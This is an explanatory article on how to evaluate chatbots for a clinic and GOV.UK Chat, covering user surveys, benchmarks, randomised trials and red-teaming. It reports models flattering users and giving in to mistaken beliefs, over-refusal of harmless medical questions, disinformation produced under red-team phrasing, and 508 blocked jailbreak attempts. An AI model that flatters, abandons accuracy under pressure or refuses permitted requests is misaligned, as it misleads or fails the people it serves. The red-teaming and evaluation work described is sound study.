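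A pharmacist who checked Alexa's two definitions would have found nothing dangerous. Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 of the harmful cases and blamed the assistant alone in 13, the user alone in 20 and both in 11. In many of the 20, the assistant had answered the question correctly, but the user had left out an important detail or misunderstood the reply. Expert review of the answers could easily miss such cases, but a researcher can catch them by asking the user, "What would you do now?"

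In two cases, people ignored a warning that came with misleading information. Some participants trusted Siri because it displayed their question on the screen and offered several websites to choose from. One said this let them follow how the system worked. But the displayed question showed only that Siri had recognized their words, and people still chose harmful actions based on the websites.

The researchers had planned to classify the errors using existing lists of medical mistakes, but those lists didn't cover errors that built up over several questions or errors for which the person and the assistant shared the blame. They wrote a new list from what they had seen. One error on it is leaving out a vital detail after the assistant fails to understand. For example, one participant told Siri about a man who had clutched his chest and fallen down. Siri misheard, so the participant asked only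 what to do if someone falls, and ended up planning to keep a possible heart-attack victim still and check for bleeding. The clinic's patients could make the same error after the chatbot misunderstands a typed question, and one session might be enough to discover this.

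## What do benchmarks and red-teaming show that user ratings cannot, and what do they miss?

Suppose the clinic's pharmacist writes 300 questions that patients might ask, works out the correct answer to each, and runs the chatbot on all of them. Whoever judges the chatbot's answers will know the correct ones, unlike most patients. But no patient takes part, so the clinic learns nothing about whether the chatbot is easy to use.

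### What a fixed set of questions adds

Someone with a reference answer can notice what the chatbot left out. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial, describes an evaluation in which four chatbots made errors such as omitting emergency precautions related to miscarriage, recommending that infants drink water, and suggesting that heartburn was probably benign without considering the patient's history. A user could find answers like these clear and kind, and rate them highly.

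The pharmacist can also ask about rare but dangerous topics instead of waiting for a patient to bring them up. The chatbot in the earlier example got one in five questions about children's doses wrong, but 12 user sessions had only a 6% chance of revealing the problem. If the pharmacist asks 12 questions about children's doses and recognises every wrong answer, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8^12, or 93%.

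A language model's answers vary, so it also helps to ask each question more than once. A patient who has one conversation can't tell whether another patient with the same symptoms would get different advice. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* repeated patients' questions about breathing problems to three models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most consistent and gave the highest share of clinically acceptable answers, but all three models made major safety errors, particularly in urgent, high-risk cases.

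Fixed questions are especially useful when a supplier changes the model. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) compares 855 answers about mental health from each of more than two dozen models. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash advised consulting a professional in 90.4% of its answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 80.7%. The lower rate isn't necessarily a fault, since some questions don't need a professional, but a clinic would want to know about the change. A survey of 12 patients would almost certainly not reveal it.

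Giving both versions the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the clinic's old and new versions get the same 250 of the 300 questions right and the same 20 wrong. Only the old version gets 22 of the remaining questions right, and only the new version gets the other 8 right. The old version scores 90.7% and the new one 86%. If each version had answered a different set of 300 questions, a gap of that size would fall just short of statistical significance. With the same questions, the 270 on which the versions agree don't affect the difference in scores. If the versions were equally good, the other 30 would split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 22 to 8 would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The new version is probably worse on questions like these.

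### Half the answers were problematic, but to which questions?

*Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), a study in *BMJ Open*, is an expert audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. In February 2025, the researchers asked each chatbot 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers. According to BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead lay users to ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance.

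CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that the experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. Users would probably have missed many of these problems because the chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats. The chatbots refused only two questions, and none gave a fully accurate list of references.

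However, the 49.6% doesn't measure how often chatbots mislead people in everyday use, because the researchers chose subjects in which misinformation is common and wrote prompts to push the chatbots towards it. They acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The chatbots they tested are also nearly two years old.

To estimate its chatbot's error rate, the clinic would have to know how often its patients ask such questions. Suppose 5% of their questions resemble the ones in the audit, and the chatbot gives problematic answers to half of those but to only 4% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.04, or about 6%. An audit of difficult questions can provide an estimate of the chatbot's error rate on them, but only records of real conversations can show how often patients ask them.

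The format of the questions also mattered. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, and closed questions, which have a fixed set of possible responses, produced the other nine. Patients mostly ask open-ended questions, so a clinic that tests its chatbot with multiple-choice questions may underestimate how often it gives highly problematic answers.

Small audits have the same sampling problems as small user tests. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* gave each of five chatbots 20 prompts about hand, foot and mouth disease. ChatGPT gave one unsafe answer (5%) and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, gave three (15%). The researchers found no significant difference. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 24% for ChatGPT and 5% to 36% for Doubao, so the study can't show which is safer.

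### Why a high benchmark score can mislead

The most thorough review of benchmarks is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-nine experts examined 445 benchmarks presented at leading conferences and found weaknesses in nearly all of them.

One common weakness is the choice of questions. About 12% of the benchmarks used only material that was easy to obtain, and another 27% used some such material. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on that contest wouldn't predict how well it handles harder numbers. Medical exams are a limited test of clinical performance for a similar reason, because an exam question usually supplies the relevant details, while a patient may forget to mention her kidney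 disease.

Leaked questions can also raise scores. The text that a language model learns from may include a benchmark's questions and answers. If a share c of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, while its accuracy on new questions is a, its score will be:

c + (1 − c)a

A model that is right 70% of the time on new questions will score 79% if 30% of the benchmark has leaked and it answers all the leaked questions correctly. About 38% of the benchmarks in the review reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes leaks more likely. Models did significantly better on GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, than on a new set of similar questions. The clinic can reduce this risk by writing its own questions and keeping them private.

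The scoring can be wrong as well. A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but someone has to interpret a paragraph of advice, and experts are expensive. About 17% of the benchmarks used an LLM judge for at least some of the scoring. One reason for caution is that, in the earlier experiments with users' complaints, the judge often scored an answer with better style higher than one that had fixed the fault.

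In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and, after excluding eight benchmarks with technical problems, checked which of the rest ranked the models in similar ways. If benchmarks measure what their names suggest, two benchmarks for refusing harmful requests should agree more with each other than with a reasoning benchmark. But when the researchers separated benchmarks scored by LLM judges from all the others, sharing this scoring method predicted similar rankings much better than sharing a subject did. The judges may have been rewarding something other than the subject being tested, such as a certain style, or the tasks given to LLM judges may have something else in common.

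Benchmarks for the same aspect of safety often ranked models differently. On refusal and bias, the correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was frequently close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the benchmarks are badly made, because "bias" may cover several unrelated things. Either way, the clinic learns very little from a supplier's claim that its model came top for safety unless the supplier names the test.

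Some tests seem to measure the wrong ability. One question in BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose the man because of a stereotype, or because it reasons too poorly to detect that information is missing. BBQ's accuracy score ranked models in an order closer to that of reasoning benchmarks than to that of other bias benchmarks.

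A model can score well on one kind of safety by doing worse on another. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of answering harmless ones. If the clinic's chatbot refused every question about medicines, it would get a perfect score on a test of dangerous questions about them, but it would also refuse to tell a mother the right dose of paracetamol.

Most benchmarks also consist of single questions, but patients argue with the answers they get. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that models abandoned medical accuracy to agree with a user's mistaken belief 2.8 times as often in conversations with several turns as in single exchanges. A chatbot could give the right dose in the pharmacist's overnight test and then give in when a patient insists that her sister takes twice as much.

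Benchmarks can still support narrow claims. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths, and their main objection is to using it as evidence of general logical reasoning. The pharmacist's 300 questions could support a claim about how accurately the chatbot answers that kind of question. But benchmarks can't reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's offline tests looked good before the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because they didn't test for flattery.

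### When the model knows the answer and the user doesn't get it

A chatbot can also pass a benchmark but fail to help people. The best evidence is a randomised trial that Bean, Payne and colleagues reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems. In one, a student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, choosing from five options that ranged from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

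The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Most completed two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

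The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no participants involved.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 65% | 49% | 56% |

The participants did much worse than the models. In all three chatbot groups, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group did about as well on the course of action and had 1.76 times the chatbot groups' odds of naming a relevant condition. This suggests that people would have done at least as well with a search engine.

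The table shows that the models named a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario. This was partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. One person with symptoms of gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

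Participants also had trouble telling the models' correct suggestions from the incorrect ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Small differences in wording could also have serious consequences. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean, Payne and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important clue that a doctor would have asked about.

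### Neither exams nor simulated patients predicted the result

To test whether a cheaper method could have predicted these failures, the researchers scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores had little relationship to how well people did using the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

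The lack of a relationship is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because some conditions had very few exam questions (tinnitus had only six), and scores based on so few questions are too imprecise to predict much. The size of the gap is more convincing. A clinic that relied on the exam scores would have badly overestimated how much the chatbot helped people.

Simulated patients were also a poor guide to how real people would do. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, considerably better than real people. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

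When simulated patients' accuracy in choosing a course of action was 10 points higher in one scenario than in another, real participants' accuracy was only about two or three points higher. The two groups' accuracy in naming conditions was unrelated. The simulations might still show that a chatbot gives bad advice, but they couldn't show which situations would confuse real people.

### Would newer models or better-informed users help?

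The three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to today's chatbots. On their own, the models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. More medical knowledge could hardly improve that, so a newer chatbot would have to help mainly by asking better questions and explaining its answers more clearly. Current models may well do both, but a higher exam score wouldn't show it. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and people with real symptoms might give more details or take more care.

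Users with medical training can get much more from a chatbot. In a trial with 68 students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, versus 32.4% for those without. Medical students probably know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions make sense. The diseases were also less familiar than the common conditions in the UK trial, so the students had more to gain.

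Even when clinicians use a language model, their patients may not benefit much. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial that, unlike an exam, measured what happened to patients. In 16 Kenyan primary care facilities, 103 clinicians worked with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the help and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After statistical adjustment, the result was compatible with anything from a sizeable reduction in failures to a slight increase.

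### What wrong suggestions do to people who know the subject

The UK trial shows that people can fail to benefit from a good chatbot. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm a bad one can do, by studying caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps, a US benefit with complicated rules.

The researchers built a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions, based on errors that government auditors had found in real cases. Two experts confirmed each answer. Then 125 caseworkers, who had about four years' experience on average, each answered 45 questions drawn from part of the benchmark. The 31 in the control group worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a suggestion from a "chatbot" with each question. Language models wrote the suggestions, but the researchers selected them in advance with experts' help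 so that they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

| Accuracy of the chatbot | Caseworkers' average accuracy | Gain over working alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 49% | |
| 53–73% | 57% | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 73% | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 76% | 27 points |

Better chatbots therefore helped more, so benchmark accuracy matters, but the gains levelled off. Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right, because they rejected some good advice. Gosciak and colleagues believe they did so because of a lack of trust.

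The averages also don't show how much harm wrong suggestions do. The researchers examined this with 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. Let n be caseworkers' accuracy without a suggestion, r their accuracy after a right one and w their accuracy after a wrong one. A chatbot with accuracy A leaves their overall accuracy unchanged when Ar + (1 − A)w = n, so the break-even accuracy is (n − w)/(r − w). The study doesn't report the last column below, which is calculated from the others.

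| Difficulty | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Even a poor chatbot would help caseworkers with hard questions, because they rarely knew the answers, but a chatbot that was right 75% of the time would make them worse on easy ones. The figures for easy questions are rough because there were only four, and the researchers classified them as easy because the control group had done well on them, so some of that group's 75% may have been luck. Still, a single benchmark score can't show whether a chatbot will help, because that also depends on what its users already know. If a clinic's receptionists already know the opening hours, for example, a chatbot that is sometimes wrong about them can only do harm.

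*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar mixture of benefit and harm among doctors.

The experiment was easier than real use in one important way, because caseworkers didn't have to write their own prompts. The multiple-choice format may also have made the technology look more accurate than it is. When the researchers tested a real chatbot for caseworkers on 89 of the questions, its accuracy was 85% with multiple-choice answers but 76% with free-form answers.

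### Measuring decisions instead of opinions

Both studies also asked people what they thought of the chatbots. In the UK trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, so a satisfaction survey alone would have made GPT-4o look successful. Yet they had done worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing what to do.

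The caseworkers' opinions were even less informative. The correlation between the accuracy they perceived and the chatbot's actual accuracy was 0.04. With 94 people, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.16 to 0.24, so any real relationship was weak. They said they had followed about 70% of the chatbot's suggestions, and how often they agreed with it didn't differ significantly with its quality.

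The researchers recorded people's answers and found a 19-point gap between caseworkers who used the best chatbots and those who used the worst. If they had asked only for opinions, the chatbots would have looked much the same. The clinic could do something similar by giving patients a realistic problem and checking what they decide to do.

Users' opinions can still contain some information. Participants in the UK trial were more confident, on average, when they had chosen the right course of action. But a clinic can't use an average difference to identify which confident patients are about to stay at home with a brain haemorrhage.

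### What a red team can prove

In red-teaming, one successful attack proves that a failure can happen. If a tester gets the clinic's chatbot to recommend a fatal combination of medicines, the clinic has a fault to fix, no matter how many patients are satisfied.

The success rate is much harder to interpret because it depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of working and the attempts are independent. By the same formula as for user tests, a tester who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. Two teams that make different numbers of attempts could therefore report very different results for the same chatbot. A skilled tester also learns from each failure, so the chance of success may rise faster than the formula predicts.

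How testers phrase their requests can matter even more. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, one chatbot's failure rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the phrasing.

*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports that even the most resistant model produced medical disinformation in 35 of 50 cases (70%). The researchers describe this as simulated red-teaming that does not reflect routine clinical use. The rate is relevant to someone worried about people who want to spread false health claims, but it is almost no help in estimating the risk to a patient who sincerely asks about her own tablets.

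Testers also find mainly the faults they know how to recognise. A computer security specialist might get the clinic's chatbot to reveal another patient's appointment but overlook a dangerous dose that a pharmacist might notice. If the clinic asks testers to check only that the chatbot protects patients' privacy, they may never ask it about medicines. A team with one afternoon will probably try the obvious things and may not have time for long conversations in which the chatbot's advice gradually gets worse.

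Automated testers let researchers study how chatbots respond to people in crisis, whom user tests usually exclude for good reason. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* describes a test of nine chatbots in which a language model played users with different psychological vulnerabilities, for up to ten exchanges per conversation. Because the simulated users had instructions to draw out worrying replies, the results can't show how often such replies occur in ordinary use. Simulated patients also may not behave much like real ones, as the UK trial found.

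A red team that finds nothing provides weaker evidence than one that finds a fault. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the attacks aren't a random sample of what patients ask. If a supplier reports that its red team found no serious problems, the clinic should ask who the testers were, how long they had and what they were looking for.

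## What did GOV.UK Chat's surveys and accuracy checks show side by side?

The clinic is invented, but the British government has tested a real chatbot with nearly all of these methods and published many of the results. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. It searches the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website, and gives the relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. Between a test in 2023 and a pilot in late 2025, its measured accuracy rose considerably, but the share of satisfied users hardly changed. The surveys were too small to show whether users care about accuracy.

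### Two surveys, two years apart

The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that colleagues tried to break the prototype, then about a dozen users tried it, with positive results. The team next invited 1,000 people to a private pilot and analysed 157 responses to the first survey. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Experts checked a sample of answers and found that accuracy fell short of the standard GOV.UK needs. In a few cases, the chatbot presented incorrect information as fact.

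The UK government's November 2024 press release, *Government's experimental AI chatbot to help people set up small businesses*, said that earlier trials had shown "strong user satisfaction as over two-thirds found it helpful". But the two-thirds figure is for usefulness, and the satisfaction figure was slightly lower.

In October 2025, the team gave 641 people a test version of the GOV.UK app that included the chatbot. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 73% of those surveyed found it useful and 64% were satisfied. It also reports that accuracy had risen from 76% at the "earliest benchmark" to 90%.

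| | 2023 pilot | 2025 app pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey responses | 157 | 45 |
| Found it useful | Nearly 70% (62–76%) | 73% (59–84%) |
| Satisfied | Just under 65% (57–72%) | 64% (50–77%) |
| Measured accuracy | 76% or 80% | 90% |
| Language model | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 |

The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals, like those for the clinic's 12 users. The published results give percentages, not counts, but 33 of 45 people would be 73% and 29 of 45 would be 64%.

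The 2023 accuracy figure is uncertain because the team doesn't say when it measured the 76%. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records a minister, Lord Vallance, telling Parliament that 80% of answers in the 2023 test were accurate. Errors may therefore have fallen to 10% from 20% between the surveys, rather than from 24%.

### Could the surveys have detected the improvement?

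With 157 responses in one survey and 45 in the other, an observed change in satisfaction would have to be about 16 points to be statistically significant. A real change would have to be about 20 points for the surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The results are compatible with anything from a 16-point fall in satisfaction to a 15-point rise.

Even a large effect of accuracy on satisfaction could be smaller than that. Suppose each person rates one answer. Let R be the share who are satisfied after an accurate answer and W the share who are satisfied after an inaccurate one. If errors fall from 24% to 10%, satisfaction rises by:

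0.14 × (R − W)

If every accurate answer satisfied its user and no inaccurate one did, satisfaction would have risen by 14 points, and these surveys would probably not have detected it. It might be more realistic to assume a gap of 8 points between satisfaction with accurate and inaccurate answers, because that was the gap when readers judged whether GPT-3's high-accuracy and low-accuracy medical answers were valid. Satisfaction would then rise by about one point, and each survey would need roughly 30,000 responses to have an 80% chance of detecting that.

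However, people in the app pilot asked about four questions each and rated the whole experience. If a single inaccurate answer were enough to leave someone dissatisfied, the share dissatisfied would fall from 67% (1 − 0.76^4) to 34% (1 − 0.9^4). The surveys would probably have detected a change that large, so they are some evidence against the idea that users notice every error and are dissatisfied after even one, though that idea was already unlikely.

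The surveys could not detect a fall in errors from 24% to 10% unless users reacted very strongly to it, so they don't show that users were indifferent.

A survey in between might have been more informative. The team tested a web version from November 2024 and analysed 576 survey responses. Comparing those with the 157 from 2023 would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 12 points, but the team's account of the pilots gives no satisfaction figure for the web version.

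### What else changed between the surveys

More responses would have made the comparison more precise, but the users had changed as well as the accuracy. The Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) explains that the web pilot was for people who used GOV.UK to help run a business. The app testers installed an unreleased app on their iPhones, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most of the public.

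Users' expectations may also have risen. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) cites figures from Ofcom, the communications regulator, that 54% of adults say they use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. An answer that impressed a first-time chatbot user in 2023 might have disappointed a regular user in 2025.

Non-response could matter even more. The 45 responses equal 7% of the app testers. If the other 596 people had all been satisfied, overall satisfaction would have been 98%, and if none had been, it would have been 5%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey can't show where between them the true figure lies.

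The better model may also have made people wait longer. The Government Digital Service says that the latest leading models have been more powerful but slower, and its chatbot took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer. In a separate study, 144 people gave feedback on answers at four speeds and in three response modes. Satisfaction increased when the team simulated faster answers, though the published account doesn't give the size of the increase. Longer waits could therefore have cancelled out some of the benefit of greater accuracy.

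A team that judged the chatbot only by satisfaction might switch to a faster, less accurate model. GOV.UK Chat's developers say accuracy matters most to them, and they are considering another way to shorten the wait: showing the start of an answer before the chatbot has finished writing it. People liked this in testing, but the chatbot currently checks each answer for safety before the user sees it, so the team would first have to redesign some of its safeguards.

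### What the other methods contributed

The surveys were a small part of the team's research, which used several methods. More than 10,000 people asked about 26,500 questions across the web and app pilots.

| Method | Size | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task-based tests | 99 people, five timed tasks each | How quickly and successfully people find information |
| Diaries | 15 people for a week, with 30 hours of interviews and observation | When and why people use the chatbot |
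| Scoring in the web pilot | 419 conversations and 1,084 question–answer pairs | Accuracy, and the kinds of error |
| Answer review in the app pilot | 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope | Quality of answers to real questions |
| Analysis of user journeys | 4,764 journeys | Where people go before and after asking |
| Close reading | 29 conversations | Why particular conversations go wrong |
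| Observation in the app pilot | 12 people from three groups | Problems with the new design |

The 2023 satisfaction figure had no baseline. When readers of the team's blog asked how the chatbot compared with searching the website, a data scientist replied that the existing measures of search satisfaction weren't suitable for a comparison. According to an official record that DSIT, the government's technology department, published in October 2025, the later web pilot showed that the chatbot was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK alone, but "comparable" to using the site's search box. Whether the chatbot saves time therefore depends on what people would otherwise have done, and it could still save a lot of time for someone who would have phoned a call centre.

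The team read the logs and noticed that people sometimes got no answer because they phrased questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence. The team then let the chatbot ask clarifying questions. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. A satisfaction score might have suggested that some people were unhappy, but not this solution.

If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the 88% of in-scope questions that got an answer, then about 79% of in-scope questions (0.88 × 0.90) got an accurate answer. The other 21% would have got either an inaccurate answer or none. These outcomes have different consequences, since someone who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere.

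Assessors label an answer "accurate" only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many "inaccurate" answers cover only part of a question, so the 10% is not the share of answers that state something false. The Government Digital Service treats factual accuracy and completeness as separate criteria, alongside relevance, reliability, safety and whether an answer keeps to the guidance that the chatbot found. Publishing separate results for factual accuracy and completeness would make it much easier to judge the risk to users.

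If the 90% came only from the 1,338 answers in the app review, and these were independent, its confidence interval would be about 88% to 91%, so sampling error is a much smaller problem than for the survey. Scoring errors could matter more, because the team combines experts' judgements with automated tools, including LLM judges. In its accounts, the team doesn't report how often the experts and the tools agree.

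### Users who expected to spot the errors

The team also asked users what they understood about the chatbot's mistakes. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) lists three misunderstandings. Some users thought the chatbot would be wrong only if they asked their question badly. Some thought it couldn't be wrong because its information came from GOV.UK. Others believed they could spot any inaccuracies.

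The government's reputation probably encouraged this confidence. In design tests, users took the crown logo as a sign that the chatbot was trustworthy, so a shop's chatbot might get lower ratings for the same answers.

The designers responded with a series of timed messages explaining how a language model can produce false information that sounds confident. After these and other changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could be inaccurate. That share was much higher than before, but the researchers had also changed the way they asked about it, which may explain some of the rise.

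The 80% figure may not apply to the app either. According to the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), the designers condensed the introduction to three short screens, one of which warns that AI can make mistakes. They say they kept the content clear but give no new figure for how many people understand the warning. Each answer still links to the guidance behind it, which makes it easier for users to check the answer if they choose to.

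### The 508 blocked attacks

During the web and app pilots, people tried 508 times to "jailbreak" the chatbot, or trick it into an inappropriate or harmful reply. The team says its safeguards stopped every attempt. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3/508, or about 0.6%. Assuming one question per attempt, about 2% of the questions in the pilots were jailbreak attempts. At that rate, a million questions would include about 19,000 attempts, and just over 100 would succeed if the success rate were 0.6%.

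But the bound holds only if the attempts were independent and typical of those to come. If the 508 attempts came from 50 people who each kept repeating one trick, they would count as only about 50 independent attempts, and the bound would rise to 6%. Determined attackers may also be more skilled than curious members of the public. The team changed the language model and the safeguards between the pilots, so some of the attempts tested a system that is no longer in use.

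The team's account doesn't explain how it counted attempts to trick the chatbot. If it relied on the safeguards to identify them, any attempt that got past unnoticed would be missing from both the successes and the total.

Specialists also tested the chatbot. DSIT reports that it was resilient overall in both jailbreaking tests with the government's AI Security Institute and a separate security check, but warns that nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail. The 508 failed attempts are good evidence that casual attacks rarely work.

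### Since the launch

The chatbot was released in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026, and the government officially launched it on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service said that performance matched the recent pilot, but gave no new survey results. Its August post on the app's design has no new accuracy or satisfaction figures either. The app had 563,000 registered users in May (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*), so the first 7,800 people to use the chatbot may not be typical of later users.

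Outside experts soon found mistakes. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, tested the chatbot in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports a good answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest means someone has to file a tax return. But when the testers asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot wrongly answered that no capital gains tax would arise. Tax can be due because the rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value.

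In another question, an imagined pensioner with a £33,000 pension asked whether to repay a winter heating payment. The chatbot began with a confident no, which is correct only if the person's total taxable income is no more than £35,000. The question mentioned only the pension. The answer went on to suggest checking total income, but a relieved reader might stop at the first line and give it a thumbs-up.

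LITRG says its tests suggested accuracy below 90% on tax, but acknowledges that its sample was much smaller and covered only one subject. Both results can be right. If a third of questions were about tax and the chatbot got 75% of those right, it could still reach 90% overall by getting 97.5% of the others right. Tax is one of the subjects people ask about most, so a separate accuracy figure for it would be useful.

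The consumer organisation Which? also found omissions. An answer about tax on rental income correctly said that the first £1,000 is tax-free, but didn't explain that a landlord must choose between that allowance and deducting actual expenses. To report an omission like this, users have to open the three-dot menu next to the text box. Which? points out that taxpayers who rely on a wrong answer still owe the tax and may face a penalty.

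## How can user testing be designed and combined with other methods to give stronger evidence?

The clinic has 12 patients and a pharmacist with a few spare hours, while GOV.UK Chat's team could study more than 10,000 users. The clinic can still get much stronger evidence, mostly by making better use of sessions like the ones it has already run.

### Changes to the session

The most useful change is to have qualified people mark the answers that patients received. The clinic would save each conversation, remove the patient's name and ratings, and mix in some answers that staff wrote. Two assessors would separately mark every answer without knowing whether the chatbot or staff wrote it. After the session, each patient could note who the question was about, so that the assessors know, for example, when a medicine was for a toddler.

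Marking doesn't show what people take from an answer, so the clinic needs to set tasks with a known right decision and score what people decide, as the UK medical trial and the caseworker trial did. In 25 of Gosciak and colleagues' 770 questions, the correct answer changed with details about the client. For example, an elderly client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a younger one without a disability could not. The clinic could similarly ask half its participants to choose a painkiller for a healthy adult and the other half to choose one for someone who takes a blood thinner. If both groups choose the same painkiller, the conversations will show whether people didn't mention the blood thinner or the chatbot ignored it.

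Some participants won't concentrate. In the caseworker trial, 37% failed a question that checked whether they were paying attention. The researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted at work too, and reported the attentive group's results separately. The clinic should do the same, since patients looking after a crying child are probably no more attentive than the caseworkers.

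The clinic can also plant errors to find out how many its own patients catch. Suppose 40 people each read ten prepared answers, two of them wrong, and they catch 16 of the 80 errors. The catch rate is 20%, with a confidence interval of about 13% to 30%, or somewhat wider after allowing for clustering. If patients then report four wrong answers in a month of real use, the true number is probably nearer 20, and higher if some people notice errors without reporting them. This assumes the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, so the pharmacist should copy them from mistakes the chatbot has made.

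Participants should judge answers about an imagined patient's medicines, not their own. Before they leave, the researcher should give them written corrections so that nobody goes on believing a false answer. The clinic can ask for ratings before and after this debriefing, as Warren and colleagues did. In their experiment, labels showing the chatbot's confidence or sources slightly changed people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The later rating is therefore less likely to reflect how the answer was presented.

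### A comparison, a follow-up and the people who didn't answer

If 70% of patients make the right decision with the chatbot, the clinic still needs a control group to tell whether the chatbot improved decisions or made them worse. The control group should use whatever patients would otherwise use, such as a search engine or the clinic's phone line. According to the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, the principles of a robust evaluation are the same for AI as for any other programme. People in the control group may ask another chatbot, so the clinic should record what each person used.

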